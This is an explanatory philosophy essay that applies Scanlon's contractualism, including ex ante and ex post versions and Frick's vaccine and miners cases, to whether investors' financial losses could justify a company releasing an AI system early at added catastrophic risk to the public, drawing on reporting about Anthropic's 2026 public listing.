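# Contractualism and imposed risk: can investors' losses justify exposing the public to catastrophe?

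## Justifying an action to each person

Contractualism is a theory of what makes an action wrong. Its best-known version is in T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. It holds that people whose actions affect others should be able to justify those actions to each of them individually. Larger total gains to other people do not justify an action to someone it leaves badly off. Under utilitarianism, by contrast, the right action is the one with the best sum of everyone's gains and losses. Philosophers first developed contractualism using examples in which everybody knows what will happen to whom. But most harmful activity only puts people at risk, and since the late 1990s philosophers have argued about whether the theory can handle such cases.

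Suppose a company has built a powerful AI system and can either release it now or hold it back for some months of safety work. Releasing it now exposes every member of the public to an added probability p of death. Delay costs each of the company's investors part of the return they expected. Each person on either side has a complaint, meaning a reason of their own to reject a rule. The strength of a complaint depends on how much the rule burdens that person compared with the alternatives. Can an investor's complaint against delay outweigh an exposed person's complaint against immediate release?

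To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 100 million people are exposed, delay costs each of 100,000 investors $20,000, and p is 1 in 100,000.

### Principles rather than single acts

Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if principles "that no one could reasonably reject" would disallow it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*). People therefore accept or reject principles, not individual acts. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, explains a principle as a claim that certain considerations give anyone sufficient reason to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. So the company has to justify a general principle to the public rather than this one release, something like "a developer may release a system before the safety work is finished whenever delay would cost investors a substantial part of their return".

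This matters because the effects on each person add up. If companies make fifty such releases under the principle, an exposed person's added risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2,000. An investor with shares in all fifty companies would also lose money from fifty delays, so adding up the effects doesn't automatically favour either side.

People also have reason to want assurance, which Scanlon, following John Stuart Mill, calls security. He uses promises as an example. If a promise lapsed whenever breaking it would help a third party a little more than keeping it would help the person who received it, promises would be worthless. Anyone who wants to rely on promises can therefore reject that exception, even if a particular breach would hardly hurt her. Similarly, a person exposed to a risk can argue that she has reason not to live under a rule that lets others risk her life for a financial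 return, even in years when nothing goes wrong. Scanlon offers no measure of how much this adds to a complaint. He says many principles are only schemas, and someone still has to judge whether the reasons for an exception are good enough.

He has also corrected his earlier view of cases such as pollution, where each act does almost no harm but the total is harmful. He now thinks that in most of these cases the wrong is breaking a norm that people need and have established. Where there is no such norm, people have to help establish one as well as behaving well themselves. The company is in roughly that position if p is tiny for any single release and many companies are releasing.

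### Whose reasons count

The theory depends heavily on the word "reasonably", and critics suspect that the word presupposes the moral conclusions the theory was supposed to explain. Scanlon denies this. He holds that someone could reasonably reject a principle if she has sufficient reason to, given how it would affect her life and the reasons other people have for wanting it. According to the encyclopedia entry, if a principle burdens one person but every alternative would burden someone else more, the first person has no ground for rejecting it and, if she is reasonable, withdraws her objection.

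On Gerald Gaus's view, as Scanlon describes it, a principle has to appeal to each person's own values, whatever they are, so one person who doesn't care about certain others can block a duty to help them. Under Scanlon's test, an investor can't block a duty to protect the public just by being indifferent to its safety.

The outcome also doesn't depend on who the investors happen to be. Scanlon attaches reasons to standpoints, and he bases these "generic reasons" on common knowledge of what people in a given position have reason to want. Individual quirks, such as a member of the public's enjoyment of danger or an investor's peculiar craving for this particular return, therefore don't change the strength of either side's reasons.

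This device is somewhat harder to apply because sensible people differ in how much risk they will accept for a given gain. Scharding (2020), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, objects to two contractualist approaches to risk on this ground, since some people could reasonably reject their thresholds. She proposes instead to calculate the population's average risk preference and permit only thresholds below it. This takes the differences seriously, but an average is an odd justification to offer someone who is more cautious than average and has asked for one addressed to her.

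The reasons must also be personal: they have to concern what living under the principle would do to the person who raises them. As Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, notes, this shuts out appeals to the overall value of an outcome. The company therefore can't defend release on the ground that faster progress is good for the world, unless it can point to people whose own lives would go worse without it. But the restriction costs the other side something as well. Part of what people fear in a catastrophe, such as the end of a culture, is arguably not a burden on any one of them, and to that extent it can't strengthen the exposed person's complaint. (Scanlon means the theory to cover only what people owe to each other, so a loss like this may count in some other part of morality.)

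Personal objections can concern more than welfare. Someone can also object to how a principle treats her, for example if it assigns burdens by race rather than by lot. But she can't simply assert a right not to be endangered. Scanlon wants the theory to explain why anyone should treat rights as binding, and it can't do that if it assumes those rights from the start.

### Jones and the football match

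A contractualist compares the complaints in pairs. Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, stresses that these comparisons do not depend on how many other people have a similar complaint. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, explains that on the natural reading of the test, a principle fails when the largest complaint against it is larger than anyone's complaint against an alternative.

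Scanlon illustrates this with an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm, his hand is mashed, and he is getting extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, in the middle of a World Cup match with a huge audience. The match won't be over for an hour, and Jones's injury will get no worse if they wait. Scanlon says they should rescue him now, however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything close to what Jones is suffering, and the viewers' losses may not be added together to outweigh his.

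Not everyone finds this persuasive. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, a blog post of a few lines written during that summer's tournament, quoted the case and doubted that it matches commonly held convictions. The post is not entirely serious. Still, the case persuades only people who react to it as Scanlon does. Rüger gives a starker case, a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Most readers will find it harder to side with the larger group in that case.

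In the transmitter room case, Scanlon rules out aggregation, which means adding up the burdens or benefits of different people to decide what is right. Like utilitarianism, ordinary cost-benefit analysis aggregates. On the invented figures, release brings 1,000 expected deaths. An analyst who prices a death at $10 million puts the cost of release at $10 billion, compares it with the investors' $2 billion, and recommends delay. Suppose instead that there are a million investors rather than 100,000, each still standing to lose $20,000. Their total rises to $20 billion and the analyst recommends release, although no individual on either side has more at stake than before.

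A contractualist finds that flip objectionable. In a pairwise comparison, one investor's $20,000 meets one exposed person's complaint, and if the exposed person's is the stronger, it stays stronger with a billion investors. (Some philosophers relax the ban and let weaker complaints add up against a stronger one when each is serious enough in comparison with it. This is partial aggregation.)

The investors are much like the football audience, but it doesn't follow that the exposed people win as Jones did. Jones is already in pain, and everyone knows that he is the one suffering, while any given exposed person will most likely be fine.

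### A chance of death, or a death?

So what is she complaining about? Suppose it is the added chance of dying. On the analyst's prices, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 million loss comes to $100, and a single investor's $20,000 swamps it. Her complaint would win only if p were above 1 in 500. Suppose instead that the complaint belongs to whoever turns out to die. Then a death stands against $20,000, and the investor loses by a wide margin. (Scanlon wouldn't accept dollars as a measure of how strong a reason is. They are useful here only for showing the size of the gap.)

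Ex ante contractualism measures complaints by each person's prospects before the act, so a risked harm counts for less the less likely it is. Ex post contractualism measures them by how people fare in the outcomes, and so includes the complaints of those who turn out to be harmed. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, distinguishes the two by when people make their objections. Fried distinguishes them by what people know. On the ex post reading, each person sees how the principle will turn out for her before she decides whether to reject it. Scanlon adopted the ex post view in his 1998 book but has since changed his mind, and credits the work of Johann Frick, the leading defender of the ex ante view.

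On the invented figures, with 100,000 investors, the cost-benefit analyst recommended delay. The ex ante contractualist awkwardly supports release, because each exposed person's complaint is worth $100 and each investor's is worth $20,000. The ban on aggregation protected Jones because his complaint was large and the viewers' complaints were small. Here the exposed people have the small complaints, and the ban stops the contractualist from counting the one thing in their favor, that there are a hundred million of them.

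The case also leaves open whether the deaths come separately or all together. If each person's risk is independent, some people will almost certainly die, probably about 1,000. If the risk is correlated, there is a 0.001% chance that everyone exposed dies, and otherwise nobody does. A catastrophe is closer to the correlated version. Each person's prospects are the same either way, so an ex ante contractualist has to treat the two alike. They look different to an ex post contractualist, because with a correlated risk, release is not certain to kill anyone. Steuwer doubts that a guarantee of harm can matter this much, since a tiny chance that nobody gets hurt would remove it. If he is right, ex post contractualists, too, have to discount harms for improbability.

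### Who bears the risk and who gains

Whether a risk can be justified to a person also depends heavily on who benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples. Bob lives in a large city and benefits every day from his own and other people's cars. One morning a careful driver kills him while he is walking his dog. Jeb is an Amish farmer who wants nothing to do with modern life, but his farm lies under a flight path, and falling aircraft debris kills him. Viewed in advance, cars were a good bet for Bob, while air travel was never a good bet for Jeb.

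Driving is a shared-benefit risk for someone like Bob because the people who bear the risk also receive the expected benefits, as with a vaccine. Flying exposes Jeb to a competitive risk, which improves some people's prospects and worsens others'. Frick calls such cases competitive at the ex ante stage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a contractualist who looks at prospects in advance can plausibly justify driving to Bob, but Jeb seems reasonable in rejecting a principle that permits flying. Unlike Bob, Jeb can't be told that the activity was in his interest when people chose to allow it.

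Release, as described so far, is a competitive risk. The investors are members of the public and face the same risk p as everyone else, but each has $20,000 to weigh against it, while a neighbour with no shares has only the risk. This doesn't settle the matter against the company, because on the ex ante reading the neighbour's complaint amounts to $100 and the investor's is much larger. Someone who condemns all competitive risks needs a further reason why the smaller complaint should defeat the larger.

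The company could also appeal to a broader principle about risky activities in general, as the encyclopedia entry suggests doing in reply to Jeb. He gets nothing from aircraft, but he benefits from living in a society where people are free to pursue their own goals, and some of those pursuits will put him at a small risk. The company could likewise tell the neighbour that she gains from a rule that lets firms build and sell new things, even if she has no use for this one. That would turn a competitive risk into a shared-benefit one simply by describing the principle more broadly. But the entry suggests this reply only for small risks of death. A principle broad enough to cover the company would treat falling aircraft debris and a chance of mass death as the same sort of thing, so the neighbour has good reason to ask for separate rules.

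## What investors can complain of when a company slows down

A company has no well-being of its own, so a loss to the company does not by itself give anyone a complaint. Someone who defends an early release on the investors' behalf has to say which people would be poorer if the company waited, and why that gives them an objection to waiting.

### Whose money it is

Stock market listings have made these people easier to find. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, joined the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold its shares at $83, valuing it at about $1.5 trillion including staff options and restricted shares, and they opened at $111.50, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, had listed in June at about $1.77 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching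 $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI is still private. By December it had delayed its listing to the first half of 2027 and was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

Some of the shareholders are themselves companies, so their losses have to be traced to their own shareholders. Going by the figures in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, and Amazon's stake makes up about 5% of Amazon's market value. Suppose a delay takes 10% off Anthropic's share price. If nothing else changes, Amazon's value falls by about 0.5%, and a saver with $5,000 in Amazon shares loses about $25.

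Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that venture funds such as Menlo Ventures and Sequoia Capital, as well as GIC, Singapore's state investment fund, hold stakes worth billions of dollars. The venture funds invest for their partners and for institutions, often pension plans and university endowments, while GIC invests for the residents of Singapore. Many of the people these funds ultimately invest for have probably never thought of themselves as investors in AI.

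### What the loss does to a life

The dollar size of a loss is a poor guide to how much it burdens someone's life. Three invented shareholders illustrate this, again with a 10% fall in the share price. A fund partner has $2 billion, half of it in the company. An employee has $500,000 in savings, all in company shares. A saver has a $300,000 pension pot, 1% of it in the company. The last column uses the cost-benefit analyst's figure of $10 million per death.

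| Holder | Loss | Share of savings | Added risk of death with the same dollar value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fund partner | $100 million | 5% | None, since the loss exceeds the price of a certain death |
| Employee | $50,000 | 10% | 1 in 200 |
| Saver | $300 | 0.1% | About 1 in 33,000 |

No contractualist could measure complaints in dollars, because the fund partner would then have a stronger objection to delay than someone else would have to certain death. The partner still has $1.9 billion, and it's hard to name anything he would do differently next year. The saver is barely affected either. If her savings were going to pay her $1,200 a month, they will now pay $1,198.80. The employee has the strongest complaint of the three because she may have lost the deposit on a home, even though the partner lost 2,000 times as much money.

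The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's seven co-founders, who each hold roughly 240 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At $83 a share, each holding is worth about $20 billion, so a 10% fall would cost each founder about $2 billion. They have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, so most of the loss would fall on the people their donations would have helped. Those people may well have serious complaints, but the founders can't claim those complaints as their own.

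The employee's position is worse than it looks because she can't easily spread her savings. The Tech Portal reports that most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days to sell, though staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. But the company could address her complaint by delaying the release and compensating its staff. Paying $50,000 to each of 5,000 employees, for example, would cost $250 million, about 0.3% of the roughly $79.4 billion that Anthropic raised for itself in the offering. That cost would be spread thinly across the other shareholders, whereas nobody can compensate an exposed person who has died.

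All of this assumes a delay of some months. Anthropic could probably survive a short pause in releases. According to The Tech Portal, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and $69.8 billion of its purchase and lease commitments fall due within twelve months. But its commitments total about $895 billion, and a halt of several years might ruin it. The employee would then lose her job and her savings together, which would give her a much more serious complaint than a 10% fall does.

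### Compared with what?

Whether an investor has gained or lost depends on the baseline, though someone might object that a return nobody has received yet can't be lost. Suppose an investor paid $83 for a share, and news of a delay leaves the price at $100. She is $17 above what she paid, $11.50 below the opening price, and $55 below the $155 that analysts at Melius Research set as a two-year target.

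Contractualists measure a burden against the alternatives, so a forgone gain counts as a burden. This is the right result. If people could complain only about becoming worse off than they already are, a drowning man would have no complaint against a principle that let bystanders ignore him, because he was already in the water when they arrived.

But a missed gain usually affects a person's life less than a loss of the same size. People make commitments, such as taking out a mortgage or choosing a year to retire, based on what they already have. If the price falls below what the employee was counting on, she has to undo some of those commitments. If it only fails to reach $155, she misses a gain she hadn't yet planned around, though her complaint is somewhat stronger if she had.

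Delay costs investors less than cancellation. Suppose an early release would add $100 to the value of a holding, and investors discount future money at 10% a year. If the $100 arrives six months later, it is worth 100/1.1^0.5, or about $95.35, so the delay costs about $4.65. The loss is larger if a rival takes the market in the meantime, but then the rival's shareholders gain, and a saver with a broad fund probably owns some of both companies.

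Price swings of this size are common and usually don't wrong anyone. The Tech Portal mentions talk in early October of a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic. The offer price a few weeks later implied a valuation half a trillion dollars lower. OpenAI cut its target valuation by $150 billion between September and December because investors were less interested than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes. Anyone counting on the higher figures was disappointed, but that alone doesn't show that anyone acted wrongly.

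The returns are uncertain too. Morningstar estimated a fair value of $92, well below both the opening price and Melius's $155. In the running example, each investor loses $20,000 for certain if the company waits. Suppose instead that an early release has a 1 in 4 chance of earning her that $20,000 and otherwise earns her nothing. An ex ante contractualist has to discount her return by its probability, just as they discount the exposed person's death. The investor's complaint drops to $5,000, and the exposed person's complaint outweighs it once p is above 1 in 2,000, rather than 1 in 500.

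An investor could reply that her loss is certain, because the share price drops on the day the company announces the delay. That is true if she has to sell that week. But traders had already allowed for the chance that the release would flop when they set the price, so the drop is smaller than the return she would have made from a successful release. Counting that full return as her certain loss would overstate her complaint.

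### Whether the profits are theirs

Investors may make the stronger complaint that the profits belong to them, so a delay takes away their property. But a claim to profits seems to presuppose that the activity earning them is permissible. Suppose a haulage firm saves money by running lorries with worn brakes. When an inspector orders the lorries off the road, the owners can't object to losing the income, because they weren't entitled to earn it that way. The AI investors' argument is circular. They argue that early release is permissible because delay would deprive them of their profits, but their claim to those profits already assumes that early release is permissible.

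Scanlon accepts that people sometimes rely on other moral claims when they object to a principle. He replies in *What We Owe to Each Other* that nobody can test every principle at once. People hold many principles fixed while testing one, and any of those can be tested in turn. He preferred this to a version of contractualism that counts only losses of well-being, though that version would have avoided the circularity of using moral claims to test moral principles.

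This reply only partly helps the investors. They can take for granted that they own their shares, that the company has to honour its contracts, and that its managers may not deceive them. So they would have a strong complaint if the managers had secretly planned a delay while selling them shares. But they can't take for granted that they are entitled to whatever an early release would earn, because that depends on the principle they are testing. The same restriction applies to the exposed person when she appeals to rights.

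Scanlon gives no rule for choosing which points to hold fixed, and that choice can decide the outcome. Someone who always treats the freedom to trade as settled and bodily safety as open to question will side with investors every time. But here it's enough that neither side may assume the answer to the question in dispute. Investors can then complain only about the effect on their lives and about having relied on what the company told them.

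Even under existing company law, Anthropic's shareholders have no claim to the fastest possible release, because they bought stakes in a company that must weigh other interests alongside theirs. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must therefore balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated public benefit, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic also warned investors that this purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at a cost to near-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

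OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation. Directors of conventional companies have less freedom to put other aims ahead of returns. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted by Boston 25 News, gives the example of Twitter. In his view, its directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by rejecting Elon Musk's offer, which was far above their advisers' valuation, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Investors in a conventional company therefore have a firmer legal expectation that managers will put returns first. They can rely on that expectation, but it can't show that exposing outsiders to a risk is permissible.

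The law doesn't guarantee that the public's interests will prevail either, since directors who have to balance stockholders against everyone else may still decide to release. The experts quoted by Boston 25 News think Anthropic has wide leeway in judging whether it is benefiting society. "Balance" could also mean adding up gains and losses across people, which contractualists object to.

### Investors chose and the public did not

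Scanlon's theory of why choices matter, which he calls the value of choice, focuses on the opportunity to choose. He thinks people have reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own decisions, and that their complaint about suffering a harm is weaker once others have given them a good enough opportunity to avoid it. This differs from the cruder view that someone who knowingly takes a risk gives up any right to complain.

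He uses the example of a city that has to dig up hazardous waste and move it somewhere safer. The work will release some chemicals, so officials fence off the site, put up signs and publicise the danger. Someone goes in out of curiosity and gets hurt. The officials can defend what they did because they protected people about as well as anyone could reasonably ask and gave them the chance to stay away. Without the fences and warnings, the officials couldn't defend themselves by pointing out that the injured person chose to go in.

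People who bought Anthropic shares in the offering had a good opportunity to stay away. The company devoted 93 pages of its filing to risks (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) and told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Buyers who disliked the prospect of safety delays could have put their money elsewhere or offered less for the shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had said in June that some investors might discount the stock because of the company's legal form. Anyone who paid less for the shares for that reason has already received some compensation for bearing the loss.

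Not every investor had that choice. The shares could qualify for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, and a saver whose pension tracks the index would then hold them without having chosen to. Someone who owns Amazon shares may have bought them because of its retail business. It is harder to answer these investors' complaints by saying that they chose this, though they also have the least at stake. The employee's case is harder to judge because she chose the job but may have had little say over how much of her pay came in shares, and the sale restrictions limit what she can do about it now.

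An exposed person has no comparable opportunity. She can't sell her share of the risk or avoid it, and she received no discount for taking it on. Insurance may not help her either, since Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. On Scanlon's account, her complaint is stronger than the probability of harm alone would make it, because a principle that permits release leaves her with no way to avoid the harm.

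Investors can answer that the company's warnings also gave them reason to expect speed. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while acknowledging that its capabilities could outpace safety. Someone who put money into a race might feel misled if the company then slowed down. That complaint would be fair if nobody had mentioned a delay, but it is weak if the company had listed the delay among the risks.

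### Reliance and the supply of capital

The investors' best case rests on reliance rather than ownership. People plan their lives around what companies tell them. Staff accept shares in place of pay, and savers decide when to retire based on a fund's value. They have reason to want assurance that managers won't change course whenever they feel uneasy. Scanlon appeals to the same interest in security in his account of promises.

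The public has a stake in this as well. If investors expect sudden halts, they will charge more for their money or withhold it, and much of what people depend on, safety research included, needs investment. An exposed person therefore has some reason of her own to want a principle that protects investors. (Patients and others who would lose from delay itself have a separate complaint, which belongs to them and not to the investors.)

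This argument has merit, but it supports advance notice more than early release. Investors can rely on a company that announces the conditions under which it will hold back a system and then keeps to them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on the day of the listing to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment, according to Hindustan Times. An investor who believed him would have more reason to complain if the company rushed than if it slowed down.

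The warnings did not stop people from investing either. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, compared with SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). This is only modest evidence, because the buyers may have assumed that a costly delay would never come. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Boston 25 News that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. If investors stopped providing capital after the first serious delay, the argument from the public's dependence on investment would be much stronger.

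### Shareholders who would rather wait

If an investor is also exposed to the risk, her complaint against a principle that slows the company is her financial loss minus the benefit to her of the reduced risk, because what counts is the principle's effect on her whole life. This is consistent with contractualists' rejection of aggregation across people, since all the gains and losses are hers.

If p is 1 in 100,000, the saver's own added risk is equivalent to losing $100 at the analyst's prices. She would lose $300 from delay, so she should narrowly prefer release. The employee should prefer it by a wide margin. If p is 1 in 1,000, the risk to each of them is equivalent to losing $10,000. The saver should then want the company to wait, but the employee still shouldn't, at least at these prices. What the fund partner should prefer is less obvious than his $100 million loss suggests. Someone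 with $2 billion would presumably pay far more than most people to avoid a given chance of dying, since he gives up so little by paying.

Nobody knows which figure for p is closer to the truth. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. This is a personal guess about AI as a whole, not one release, but it gives a sense of scale. If the total risk is 10%, then p is 1 in 100,000 if the delay would remove one ten-thousandth of that risk, and 1 in 1,000 if it would remove one hundredth. The saver should prefer delay if it removes more than about 0.03% of the total risk. The employee should prefer it only if it removes more than 5%, which is a lot to expect from a few months' work at one company.

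These sums apply only to people who own shares, and ownership is very uneven. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its offering for retail investors (Revell 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). At the offer price, those shares were worth at most $16.3 billion, or about 1% of the company. In most countries, most people exposed to the risk own nothing that an early release would make more valuable. Small and diversified shareholders have little reason to oppose a delay that reduces the risk of catastrophe even slightly. The remaining complaint comes mainly from people like the employee, and the company could meet much of it by paying her more in cash and less in shares.

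## Ex ante contractualism: complaints weighed by each person's prospects

Ex ante contractualism turns Scanlon's test into something close to a calculation. An option's expected value for a person is found by multiplying how good or bad each possible outcome would be for her by its probability, then adding the results. Her complaint against an option is the amount by which its expected value for her falls short of the alternative's. The right option is the one for which the strongest complaint against it is weakest. In the simplest case, where a person either suffers one harm or escapes it, her complaint is the harm multiplied by her chance of suffering it.

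Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, developed the version of ex ante contractualism that later critics mostly discuss. Rüger notes that the probabilities in this version depend on what people know. For example, a coin that has landed but is still covered by someone's hand has a 50% chance of being heads, even though the outcome is already settled. Several objections to the view start from this dependence on what people know.

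### Three vaccines

Frick's main example, Mass Vaccination, concerns a million young children whom a virus will kill if nobody does anything. Health officials can produce only one vaccine, and the candidates are these:

- The leg vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- The risky vaccine gives every child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of none. The children's chances are independent, so about 1,000 of them will die, and nobody can say which.
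- The selective vaccine protects 999,000 children completely. It does nothing for the other 1,000, because of a peculiarity in their genes, and the officials know who they are.

Rüger assigns a value of 10 to a life in full health, 8 to a life with one paralysed leg and 0 to death. The risky vaccine then has an expected value of 9.99 for each child. On these figures, the strongest complaints are as follows.

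| Choice | Strongest complaint against each | Better option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leg or risky | Leg: 1.99. Risky: none | Risky |
| Leg or selective | Leg: 2. Selective: 8 | Leg |
| Risky or selective | Risky: 0.01. Selective: 9.99 | Risky |

In the second row, the 8 is the complaint of a child whom the selective vaccine can't help, and who would die instead of living with a paralysed leg. As Rüger points out, her complaint is weaker than it would be if the alternative were full health, but it is still much larger than the 2 points that any other child would lose by taking the leg vaccine.

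A utilitarian would be indifferent between the risky and selective vaccines and prefer either to the leg vaccine, because each has an expected total of 9.99 million points, against 8 million for the leg vaccine. Frick thinks the risky and selective vaccines are morally far apart even though each leads to about 1,000 deaths. He calls the children who die after the risky vaccine "luckless" and those the selective vaccine can't help "doomed". With the risky vaccine, "we know that someone will die", whereas with the selective vaccine, "there is someone whom we know will die". The officials would have to explain to that child why they chose a vaccine that was never going to work for her.

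Scanlon's original ex post view implies that we should choose the leg vaccine whenever it is available, because some child is practically certain to die under either of the others. Suikkanen thinks this is wrong, because people already accept immunising children against serious but non-fatal diseases, knowing that the immunisation will kill a few.

### From one child to a million

Frick supports choosing the risky vaccine with an argument that starts from a single child, whom Suikkanen calls Clara. With Rüger's figures, it runs like this:

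1. If Clara takes the leg vaccine, her life is worth 8. If she takes the risky vaccine, its expected worth is 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0, or 9.99. The risky vaccine is better for her.
2. Someone who has only Clara to think about should do what is best for Clara.
3. Now add a second child in exactly her position, whose treatment costs Clara nothing. No interests conflict, so the right choice for each child is what it would be if that child were alone.
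4. The same is true of a third child, and of every further child up to the millionth.

The officials should therefore give them all the risky vaccine. The result doesn't depend much on the figure of 8. The risky vaccine is better for Clara if life with a paralysed leg is worth less than 9.99 to her. She should switch to the leg vaccine only if the risk of death rises above 20%.

The general form of this reasoning is the ex ante Pareto principle, on which an option should be chosen if it gives every person better prospects than any other option. The principle fits contractualism well because the officials can justify their choice to each child separately, including those who die. Rüger words the justification as "When we had to choose, we did what was in your own best interest," which officials who chose the leg vaccine couldn't truthfully say to any child.

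The argument is also a problem for anyone who counts the dead child's complaint in full. If Clara alone is given the risky vaccine and dies, she has no complaint against whoever chose it for her. It would be strange if she acquired one merely because 999,999 other children were given it too.

In what Steuwer considers the best reply, each child has an imaginary guardian who knows all the facts, including which children have genes that make a vaccine useless. Most guardians would ask for that vaccine, but the guardians of those children would refuse it. The officials don't know which guardians would refuse, but they know some would. So the children's interests seem to agree only because nobody has all the facts, and agreement based on missing information shouldn't carry much weight.

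This reply challenges the third and fourth steps, since the children are not really in the same position. But it works only if some fact about the children already determines who will die. If a random event after the injection determines this, even perfectly informed guardians could not know who will die, and they would all choose the risky vaccine. Steuwer therefore keeps the single-person argument for risks that depend on such random events and rejects it for the others.

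### Testing a policy one step at a time

Scanlon rejected the ex ante view in 1998 because the ex ante Pareto principle has an ugly consequence. Suppose a government picks 100 people by lot from a population of a million and forces them to undergo lethal medical experiments. The knowledge gained saves 1,000 of the others from an early death. Before the draw, each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in the experiments and roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of being saved by them. Everyone's prospects improve, so nobody seems to have a complaint.

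Frick responds with what he calls the Decomposition Test. It breaks a policy into the separate actions needed to carry it out, and the people acting must be able to justify each one to everybody at the time they do it. Holding the draw passes, but carrying out the experiment fails because by then the researchers know whom they are about to kill, and she faces certain death so that each of the others can have a slightly better chance of living. Giving the risky vaccine passes at every step, because even when the nurse injects a particular child, the nurse is doing what is best for that child on the available evidence.

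The test gives the intuitive verdict, but it conflicts with the ex ante Pareto principle unless that principle applies only to single actions and not to plans. The experiments scheme was in everyone's interest at the start, so a government that rejects it leaves everyone with worse prospects than they could have had. A defender of the test can say that a person's good prospects last month don't justify what someone does to her today. This is plausible, but a critic of the vaccine can similarly say that a child's good prospects before the injection don't justify the child's death after it. Frick's defender has to reply that nobody does anything further to the child after the injection.

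Steuwer retells a wartime story that shows how much the test depends on what people know. It comes from Anatol Rapoport, who couldn't vouch for it. Bomber crews at an Allied base in the South Pacific had only a 1 in 4 chance of surviving their missions. Someone proposed drawing lots and sending half the pilots with heavier bomb loads and too little fuel to return. Those pilots would certainly die, but the other half would stay behind, so each man's chance of survival before the draw would double to 1 in 2. The base rejected the plan. The test explains the rejection, because the commanders would have to order particular men to certain death.

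Steuwer then changes the story so that all the pilots take off, and neither they nor their commanders know which planes carry bombs. A pilot who finds at the first target that his plane has no bombs flies to another base. When the commanders give the order, each pilot has a 50% chance of survival as far as anyone knows, so ex ante contractualism may now permit the plan. Steuwer considers it just as objectionable as before, and it's hard to see how concealing the result of a draw could make it acceptable to send the losers to their deaths.

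But Frick has a partial defence, because he doesn't excuse every kind of ignorance. He discusses a vaccine that won't work for some children, where only a very expensive test could identify them. Rüger reports that Frick's justification to each child appeals to "justifiable limits" on what officials can spend to find out more about her. The commanders could look inside the planes to find out who was doomed, so they can't use this justification.

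The same condition applies to the AI company. It can't weaken an exposed person's complaint by skipping a cheap evaluation that would have revealed a larger risk. If the company learns a month after release that p is ten times higher than it thought, keeping the system running is a new action, and the company has to justify it with the new figure.

### When prospects conflict

The ex ante Pareto principle doesn't apply to a competitive risk such as the early release, because each option is worse for someone. The ex ante contractualist must return to the basic rule and compare the strongest complaint on each side.

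Frick does this in his Miners case. A miner, also called Jones, is trapped in a shaft and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could instead make the mine safer for the 100 other people who will ever work there, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% and saving two lives on average.

Frick begins with a simpler choice between saving Ann from certain death and cutting Bob's risk of death from 3% to 1%. Ann has the stronger claim. Each of the 100 workers has the same claim as Bob, so none has a stronger claim than the trapped miner, and the ban on aggregation means their claims can't be added together. The company should therefore rescue the trapped miner, even though it expects one more death as a result.

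Health ministries face a version of this choice when they decide whether to spend limited money on drugs for people who already have AIDS or on prevention, which might save more people overall. *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS* (2015), a companion chapter by Frick, discusses this debate.

Frick presents the argument as a defence of giving priority to identified people. Rüger replies that it shows only that the trapped miner has priority because his claim is the largest, whether or not anyone knows who he is. If he had only a 1% chance of dying without a rescue, the workers would have stronger claims, because each of them stands to gain a two-percentage-point better chance of survival. That would be so even if everyone knew who the miner was.

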